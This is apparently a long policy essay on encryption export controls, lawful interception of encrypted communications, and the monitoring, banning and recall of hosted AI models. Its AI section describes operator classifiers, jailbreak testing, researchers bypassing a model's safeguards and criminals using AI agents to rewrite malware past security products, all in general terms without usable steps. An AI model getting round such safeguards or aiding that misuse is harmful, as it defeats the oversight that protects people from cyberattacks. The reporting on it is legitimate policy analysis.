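The Clinton administration tried again, offering to let companies export products with longer keys if they deposited copies of the keys with approved private firms. In late 1996 it agreed to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. Few people liked the new versions any better, and other governments declined to join in. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, refused to endorse the idea, and the European Commission rejected it, saying it would threaten privacy and growth and probably wouldn't work.

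The most damaging criticism came from a committee that had looked likely to support the government. Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study encryption policy. Former officials were heavily represented on its sixteen-member panel, and thirteen members had clearance to see secret evidence. The panel nonetheless concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It advised against any law banning a form of encryption within the United States and said that companies should be able to export DES easily. It also found that people could reasonably debate the policy without access to secrets.

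Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program's code online without a licence. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals court also ruled for him. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the regulations and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Karn had lost a similar case in Washington. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish software, though people often cite Bernstein's case as if it had.

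A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. In September 1999, as the bill was heading for a vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would drop them itself. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau note that this let officials keep the power that the bill would have taken away.

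The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, which was supposed to take 30 days. Programmers could post open source code, which anyone may read and reuse, after notifying the Commerce Department. Companies often still needed a licence to sell to foreign governments or to sell equipment for protecting large communications networks, and the NSA was most interested in the systems these sales involved.

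### What the controls achieved

Nobody has measured how much encryption there would have been without the controls. Diffie and Landau opposed the policy but think it prevented widespread use of encryption for about forty of its fifty years, counting from the start of the Cold War. Froomkin, another critic, thought in 1996 that it had at least delayed the spread of encryption. Vermeer considers it very likely that the controls limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, including those the NSA worried about most, could still get it.

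The commercial cost is also uncertain. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected that American companies would lose $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but nobody seems to have checked the projection against what happened. There is better evidence that foreign firms had filled the gap. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries outside the United States, and found that the products were on average about as good as American ones.

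The government also lost the confidence of people whose help it needed. When it surveyed software producers about the export rules, many did not reply because they doubted officials would do anything useful. Vermeer adds that the ill feeling, especially towards the NSA, has lasted.

The weak encryption also outlasted the rules. To comply with them, engineers in the 1990s had built "export-grade" options into the software that protects connections between browsers and websites. Most programmers stopped using these options after 2000, but many servers and devices still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could intercept a connection altered its opening messages so that the browser and the website agreed to use a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above to be secure, and by 2015 attackers could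 crack a 512-bit one in hours and then read passwords. The flaw affected Android and Apple devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. It left Americans exposed to weak encryption meant for foreigners, fifteen years after the government had abandoned the rules. Two months later researchers found a similar weakness, Logjam. In 2023 others found flaws in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries, and Vermeer connects these to export-grade encryption as well.

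### The case for delay

The controls could be useful even if they only delayed the spread of strong encryption. If a foreign ministry used a weak cipher for ten more years, the NSA could read its messages for ten more years. Outsiders can't judge how much that was worth because the evidence is secret. The thirteen cleared members of the research council's panel could see that evidence and still favoured loosening the rules. But they were judging the policy in 1996, when businesses had come to need encryption, so their conclusion is little help in deciding whether the controls were worthwhile in 1980.

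It is less clear that the controls caused the delay. Inman recalled that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods far more slowly than he had feared because there was almost no demand, even once good systems were on sale. Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulty and the cost of adding security to networks before enough people used it. When the internet created real demand in the mid-1990s, the controls lasted only a few more years. Asked in 2014 what he would do differently, Inman said he would have cared more about how quickly the new systems could protect private as well as government information, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

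The harm that police predicted was slow to appear. In 2010, a decade after export controls were relaxed, American courts authorised 3,194 wiretaps in criminal cases. Investigators met encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them getting the evidence. Blaze explains that investigators could usually get the unencrypted text or the keys from a computer. These figures date from before encrypted messaging apps became common.

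### How far the lesson applies to AI

Vermeer warns against the encryption model for AI partly because people can copy both encryption software and model weights. He also advises governments not to set national security against the success of their own companies. But he thinks the security risks from encryption were probably smaller than those people now discuss for AI, which would make delay more valuable for AI than it was for encryption.

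One conclusion from this history is that governments can't control software that people can copy unless its makers agree. This is narrower than the conclusion some people draw, that control before release doesn't work. The voluntary review supports the narrower conclusion, since researchers cooperated while the NSA asked for little. The Trump administration's request that AI companies pause some work on code-breaking mathematics also depended on cooperation.

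Whether a technology could be copied doesn't fully explain which encryption policies worked. Microsoft and Netscape disliked the 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys but obeyed it for years because they had foreign sales to lose. The Clipper key-escrow chip came from a single licensed manufacturer, so nobody could copy it, but it failed because customers didn't want it. Export controls worked on identifiable companies as long as demand was weak and foreign products were worse. They failed against Phil Zimmermann, who was giving away his encryption program, PGP.

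Only a few companies can build frontier AI, whereas Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP on ordinary computers. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track and are already restricting. In 2026 the US government also applied export controls to a model, Anthropic's Fable. Vermeer warns that if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, hardware controls may stop working too, and aggressive ones could then do more harm than good.

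The main difference that makes AI harder to restrict is demand. For more than a decade, hardly anyone wanted the encryption that the NSA was trying to restrict, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

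## Policing crime on encrypted networks

After the United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, police could no longer hope to keep strong encryption away from criminals, but they could still tap the phone network. In the early 1990s, while the Clipper chip was failing, the FBI had also successfully lobbied for a law on ordinary wiretaps.

### Wiretaps built into the network

Old-fashioned wiretaps were clipped to the copper wire that led to someone's house. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder, so the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required phone companies to build networks that let them isolate one customer's calls and pass them to police who had a court order. The company's staff had to switch on each tap. Congress authorised $500 million to upgrade older equipment. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband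 providers and to internet calling services that connect to ordinary phones.

CALEA does not require a company to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the company supplied the encryption and has the key. It also does not cover most messaging apps, so it applied to a smaller and smaller share of conversations as people moved from phone calls to apps.

Systems built for police wiretaps can also be useful to foreign spies. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into Verizon, AT&T and other carriers and might have reached the systems they use to answer wiretap orders. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November that the intruders had copied some information covered by court orders, along with customers' call records and the private communications of a small number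 of people, mostly in government and politics. The intruders also stole a lot of data from other parts of the networks, so wiretap systems do not explain the whole breach. But a list of the numbers that American police are tapping could show a foreign intelligence service which of its spies were under suspicion.

In an earlier case, in 2004 and 2005, someone used the interception software in Vodafone's Greek switches to tap about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Greek investigators never brought the eavesdroppers to trial.

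CISA responded to the Salt Typhoon hacks by advising people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps. FBI officials recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that the provider can undo when a court orders it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA itself requires carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

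American courts must report every year on wiretaps in criminal cases, so these reports are the best long-run evidence on whether encryption obstructs wiretaps. In 2010 it obstructed none. In 2015, when officials were warning that criminals were "going dark", the number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption fell from 22 to seven (The Intercept, 2016), but the figures are very different now.

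| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Police could not read the messages | Unreadable, as a share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20% |
| 2024 | About 2,300 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The latest row comes from U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and probably understates the problem, because prosecutors had not yet filed reports on 329 of that year's wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 37% of the other 1,406. They now fail to get past encryption about nine times in ten.

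The number of wiretaps has also fallen by 58% since 2015. Some of the fall may come from investigators not applying for wiretaps because they expect encryption to make the intercepts unintelligible, and the reports cannot count those cases. But the fall also has other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration cleared a backlog in 2024, and its wiretaps then fell from 1,157 to 416. Wiretaps by Homeland Security's investigators fell from 133 to 23, which the department attributed to government shutdowns, new priorities and lost staff.

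It is harder to say how many criminals escaped as a result. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3% in 2025, to 5,633, although the number of wiretaps fell by 24%. Even when encryption hides the content, a wiretap can show who called whom and when, and police can often get the messages from a seized phone. The reports do not cover phones that police seize and cannot open, and the government's numbers on those have been poor. In 2015 a senior FBI official, Amy Hess, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", as The Intercept (2015) reported. The FBI then said that it had been locked out of 7,775 devices in a single year, but conceded in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true figure was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000.

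Encryption went from a theoretical obstacle for police to a routine one within about ten years, but nobody has shown how this affected the rate at which they solve crimes.

### EncroChat

From 2017, French gendarmes raiding drug gangs kept finding phones sold by EncroChat, a company that promised its customers anonymity. Users could set a PIN that wiped the phone, and the helpdesk could wipe it remotely, even after the owner's arrest. A phone cost about €1,000, and a six-month subscription cost €1,500.

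EncroChat's servers were in France, and in 2020 French investigators used them to get software onto the phones that let them read messages without having to break the encryption in transit. They shared the results with Dutch police and then with other countries, some of which followed drug deals and planned killings for weeks as they happened. In June EncroChat noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away.

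Silicon UK's *EncroChat Shutdown Results In Thousands Of Arrests* puts the first tally, in 2020, at 746 arrests. Three years later, Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) gave the total from the European Union's agencies for police and prosecutors, Europol and Eurojust:

- 6,558 arrests worldwide, including 197 people whom police classed as high-value targets
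- 7,134 years of prison sentences so far
- €739.7 million in cash seized and €154.1 million frozen
- 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, 163.4 tonnes of cannabis and 923 weapons seized

Police read about 115 million conversations among some 60,000 users, and there was roughly one arrest for every nine users, though some of those arrested probably never owned one of the encrypted phones. Few operations against online crime come near that rate.

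Defendants across Europe challenged the evidence, but most convictions have survived. The French state treated its method as a defence secret, so the defendants' lawyers could not check how police had collected the messages or whether any were missing. In Britain, prosecutors may not normally use messages that police intercept in transmission, but the Court of Appeal ruled in February 2021 that the software had copied these from storage on the phones. Germany's highest criminal court accepted the messages in 2022. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to decide the case.

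### ANOM

In the ANOM operation, police ran the phone company. In 2018 American prosecutors shut down Phantom Secure, which sold encrypted phones to criminals. A man who had distributed its phones was developing a new one, called ANOM, and offered it to the FBI in return for money and the chance of a lighter sentence. The FBI paid him $120,000 plus expenses. He introduced the phone to distributors who trusted him, starting with about 50 devices in Australia.

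ANOM phones secretly copied every message to a server that the police could read. American law made it awkward for the FBI to collect the messages itself, so it relied on a server in another country, later identified as Lithuania, whose authorities obtained a court order and passed on the contents. The FBI did not read messages from phones in the United States, but Australian police checked those for threats to life.

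In March 2021, police in Belgium, France and the Netherlands broke into Sky ECC, a larger rival of ANOM, the encrypted phone network secretly run by the FBI. Over the next three months, ANOM's active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000, as criminals who had just seen police break into two encrypted networks bought ANOM phones.

The operation ended on 8 June 2021. By then police had distributed more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries and collected 27 million messages. They announced more than 800 arrests and the seizure of over 30 tonnes of drugs, 250 guns and $48 million in cash and cryptocurrency. Australian defendants argued that police had intercepted the messages illegally. Parliament passed a law in 2024 confirming that police had not done so, and the High Court upheld the law in 2025.

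### Why it worked, and where the criminals went

Both operations worked without breaking a cipher. In each case, thousands of criminals had chosen to depend on one small company, and police could take over its equipment or run the company themselves. Spammers had depended on three banks in much the same way.

Hardly anyone without something to hide would pay €4,000 for a year's use of a phone that wipes itself, and French investigators estimated that more than nine in ten of EncroChat's French users were criminals. Reading everyone's messages was therefore a much smaller intrusion than it would be on a popular app. WhatsApp has about three billion users. If 300,000 of them were serious criminals, police who copied every message would be spying on 9,999 other people for each criminal.

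After 2021 the specialised networks got smaller. Police took down Exclu in 2023, Ghost, which had several thousand users, in September 2024, and Matrix, with about 8,000 accounts, that December. Europol reported that criminals were moving to a range of small or custom-built tools and also to popular apps. How many chose each is unknown. The wiretap figures show that encryption became common in American cases, but WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption for all users in 2016, so much of the rise probably came from criminals using ordinary apps rather than from EncroChat's former customers.

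The operations do not seem to have hurt the drug trade much. EU countries seized a record 419 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, the seventh record in a row, and there was no sign of a shortage. The operations did a lot of good by putting many dangerous people in prison and preventing some murders, but I doubt they had a detectable effect on the price of cocaine.

### Apple and the FBI

Popular apps and phones come from large companies that police can't easily infiltrate, so governments have pressed those companies to help. In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone would erase its contents after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that removed this limit and let a computer enter the guesses. Each guess takes an iPhone about 80 milliseconds,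 so a computer could try every four-digit code in about 13 minutes and every six-digit code in about 22 hours. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions.

Apple refused, arguing that the software would work on other iPhones and that every prosecutor in the country would ask for it. The FBI replied that it wanted help with one dead terrorist's phone. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate had just ruled that the 1789 act did not give courts the power to order such help.

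No higher court settled the matter. In March the FBI dropped the case after paying an outside firm, reportedly about $900,000, to break into the phone. The phone reportedly contained nothing important. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had not asked all of its own technical staff and their contractors before the government told the court that only Apple could help.

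### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain had a stronger law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets the government give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company may not tell anyone about the notice.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice requiring access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting puts end-to-end encryption on iCloud backups, photos and notes, so Apple holds no key and cannot decrypt them in response to a warrant. *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the notice covered American customers as well as British ones. Apple refused to build a way in, and in February it withdrew the setting in Britain, first for new users. In March a tribunal heard its legal challenge in secret.

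The Trump administration objected, and in August the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In September the Home Office issued a second notice, this time limited to British users. Apple's case lapsed because the first notice no longer applied, and Apple began a new case in July 2026. EFF objected that limiting the order to British users made it no better.

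For almost two years ministers refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judgment also records that, according to two members of the US Congress, Apple had permission to brief the American vice president and attorney general but not Congress. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that case in the first half of 2027.

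Britain seems to have got much of what it wanted anyway. Martin (2026) suggests in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that withdrawing the setting amounted to compliance, because Apple can read the backups of British customers who don't have it. Nobody has published how many cases this has helped to solve. The change harms British customers who wanted the protection, while a careful criminal can avoid the problem by not using iCloud.

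### Can access be kept for the police?

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen computer scientists, among them Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, argued that any access built for the police would in practice let intruders in too. Many modern messaging apps use a new key for each message and then delete it, so someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last year's conversations. To guarantee police access, somebody would have to keep those keys, or a second key that opens everything, and one theft could then expose years of messages. The added complexity also creates room for mistakes, as Blaze had found with the Clipper chip. If Apple built such access for Britain, it would also struggle to tell China that it could not do the same there.

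The police reply is somewhat persuasive. A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. Companies also already guard dangerous secrets. A thief with the key that Apple uses to sign iPhone updates could do enormous damage, and Apple seems to have kept it safe. Apple also holds the backup keys of everyone who hasn't turned on Advanced Data Protection, and there is no public sign that anyone has stolen them in bulk.

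Not every company protects its keys as well as Apple does. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary's. Apple's signing key is also used rarely and by few people, whereas thousands of police forces would need access to encrypted data every day. The comparison with a house search fails because that access would weaken encryption for everyone, while a warrant for one house doesn't weaken the locks on all the others.

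In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, proposed that an app's operator silently add a police officer to a suspect's chat, leaving the encryption unchanged. Critics answered that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and that whoever gained control of the feature could listen to anyone. The officials also argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew such access existed. The rush from Sky ECC to ANOM supports that argument, at least for criminals who think the next service is safer.

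The engineers have the stronger technical argument, because the break-ins they predicted have happened to systems of this kind. But the right policy also depends on how much crime lawful access would prevent, and the police have never produced a good estimate of that.

### Scanning messages before encryption

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a different approach, a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. The European Union has been arguing about it since. An app can search encrypted chats only if it checks a picture on the phone before encrypting it, which engineers call client-side scanning. The check could use the same kind of image matching that platforms run on their servers.

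A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that scanning everyone's devices amounts to bulk interception, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of child sexual abuse images, replies that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. Apple announced such a system for photos bound for iCloud in August 2021. Within two weeks, researchers had produced two different pictures that its matching software treated as the same. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

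Scanning for unfamiliar pictures would also produce many more false alarms. If Europeans sent a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise a million false alarms every day.

The EU's governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025. The exemption that let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages expired in April 2026. In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. In July, the EU adopted a new exemption, valid until 3 April 2028, that expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

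At least nine governments and the European Parliament still disagree about searching everyone else's messages. The governments want to let companies search for known and new pictures of child sexual abuse and for adults grooming children. The Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, only for known pictures and only with prior approval. In an open letter, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, who campaigns against the plan, publicised the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

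Even the agreement on encryption now looks uncertain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the negotiations, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies voluntarily scan messages on users' phones. Negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules stay in force and won't cover encrypted messages until at least April 2028.

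## Hosted AI models: monitoring, bans and recall

The operator of a hosted AI model has to process every request in readable form to answer it, whereas WhatsApp can't read the messages it carries. The operator can log what each account asked and what the model replied, while a phone company normally knows only which number called which, and for how long. It can also refuse a single request, close the account, or withdraw the model from everyone at once. No carrier, web host or bank had this much control over the misuse of telephones or email.

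### How an operator screens requests

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went only to vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable were important because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

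Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the traffic between the user and the model. If a classifier flags a request as concerning cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or as an apparent attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, an older and weaker model replies instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

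Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a real attempt at an attack, and the classifiers catch 99% of those while flagging 5% of all sessions. In a million sessions they would flag 50,000, of which 99 would be attacks, or about one in 500. A company can accept that ratio when the penalty is a slightly worse answer. It couldn't close 50,000 accounts on the same evidence, so bans usually need further investigation.

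Some people will still get round the safeguards, a practice the industry calls jailbreaking. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually succeed. It aims to make jailbreaking slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice it first.

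### Bans and misuse reports

Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic 2026). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some wrongly banned users don't appeal. The total is a poor measure of serious crime because it covers every kind of violation, including using the service from an unsupported country. It also counts a person with ten banned accounts ten times.

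Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a hacker whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents tested the hacker's malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

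Anthropic closed the accounts in each case, but often after the damage was done. One of the ShinyHunters breaches went from first access to bulk theft in hours. The thieves also stole AI access keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests appeared to the operator to come from a legitimate customer. Faked caller numbers caused the same problem for phone companies, which could trace a call to an account without learning who was behind it.

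OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that criminals were mostly using its models to speed up old methods. Google said in January 2025 that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, largely for research, translation and help with code. Anthropic's more alarming account, from September 2026, describes individuals running campaigns against many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

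These reports can't show how much misuse the companies missed. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so nobody can estimate a rate from them. The companies also write the reports themselves and want to look vigilant. Outsiders could get a better estimate by planting test cases. If a company caught 60% of testers posing as criminals and had found 300 real operations, there were probably about 500 in all, of which it missed 200. The estimate would be too low if real criminals hid better than the testers.

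A company also cannot tell whether someone it banned has stopped or gone elsewhere. In November 2025 Google described malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The malware got its instructions from a Chinese open-weight model on another company's servers, so the hackers may never have had a Google or Anthropic account to ban. Researchers studying booters could see attacks dip and then recover as customers moved, but nobody has published similar figures for AI.

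### The privacy cost

Investigators can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests over days or weeks, so the operator has to keep the requests. With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

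Unlike EncroChat's customers, nearly everyone who uses a popular chatbot is innocent, and many ask about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. A store of their conversations is useful to hackers as well as to police with a warrant. Lawyers and doctors may have promised their clients that no such store exists. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had hurt it with customers, and by September it was adding privacy protections for businesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

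Users of a hosted model already send their text to the company, so keeping it for 30 days is a smaller step than scanning messages that nobody else could read. Without these records, investigators would be unlikely to identify who was behind an attack. The loss of privacy seems reasonable for the most dangerous models, provided the 30 days don't become a year and the list of permitted uses doesn't grow.

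### The order of 12 June

Fable was available for only three days. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of what followed. An official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat.

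At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it withdrew both models from everybody. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

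Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports a more specific suspicion that a group linked to China had already accessed Mythos 5. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

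Anthropic objected that the evidence was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the researchers had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that withdrawing a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry. When it later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one instance Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company.

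If Anthropic's tests are right, the order didn't keep anything in the Amazon report out of China's reach. The government's better argument is that a small hole in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones, and that waiting to find out is dangerous with a model this good at hacking. But the government published no evidence of a larger hole. In September Anthropic said it had found no malicious use of either model except one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

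Anthropic also objected to the process, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent procedure set out in a statute. The administration had instead relied on a 2018 export law's power over emerging technologies, which an export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill that would give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

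An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What each side gave up

On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on both models. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it had disappeared.

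Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported behaviour more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff support and computing power for their research. The government accepted the safeguards, which Anthropic still described as imperfect. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

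Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale might have let the two sides settle the argument before the shutdown.

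The government got a dangerous product off the market in under five hours, whereas John Brinkley kept broadcasting to Americans for eleven years after the radio commission refused to renew his licence. But the recall was crude, because officials wanted to exclude foreign nationals and instead cut off everyone, including cyber defenders in allied countries. Neither the officials nor Anthropic could tell the users apart.

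### Review before release

American officials were testing models before the June order, with the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to let a Commerce Department unit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to trusted partners. Anthropic had told officials about Fable several times, and a person close to the company said officials approved its release.

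The export order gave companies a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, calling the result a de facto licensing regime. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and the company released the model to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky also objected, complaining in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the AI party "now has a hall monitor who is also diluting the punch".

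Much of the reviewing has since moved out of public view. CAISI publishes some of its findings, including security weaknesses in Chinese models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised it for this in a June letter, which also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining the unit in. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was taking a central role in evaluating advanced models, but the official it quoted would not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models after such reviews, and compared the system to a secret regulatory regime.

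The same secrecy surrounded the code-breaking research. The companies told officials that they had not broken the encryption but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused the research. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for such research and to see the findings first. That would go well beyond the review it arranged with academics around 1980, which let authors publish even if the agency objected.

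OpenAI and Anthropic found the mathematical weaknesses independently, so other researchers will probably find them too. A pause is still worthwhile if it gives banks and websites time to switch to newer encryption, which the weaknesses don't affect. At the start of December, the NSA publicly urged them to switch.

### The case against secret review

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of what a rejected model could do would help foreign spies choose which company to steal from. VandeHei, who broke the story, thought the government and the companies were handling the encryption problem well.

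Nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some people will suspect that the June order was further punishment, and the government has no published standard to cite in its defence. In the 1930s the radio commission used its licensing power first against a quack and then against a preacher who attacked city officials, but listeners at least knew about both decisions.

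The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw that an AI model discovers can serve either purpose. If the NSA sees such flaws first, it might prefer to keep some of them secret.

Secret government orders can still be reviewed. Police wiretaps are secret while they run, but a judge approves each one and the courts publish a count every year. The government could report how many models it had blocked and let the companies appeal to judges with security clearances, without publicly describing what the models could do. The lawsuit over the June order was possible only because the order became public within hours.

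### Three bills in Congress

Congress may replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What release depends on |
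|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval of each advanced model |
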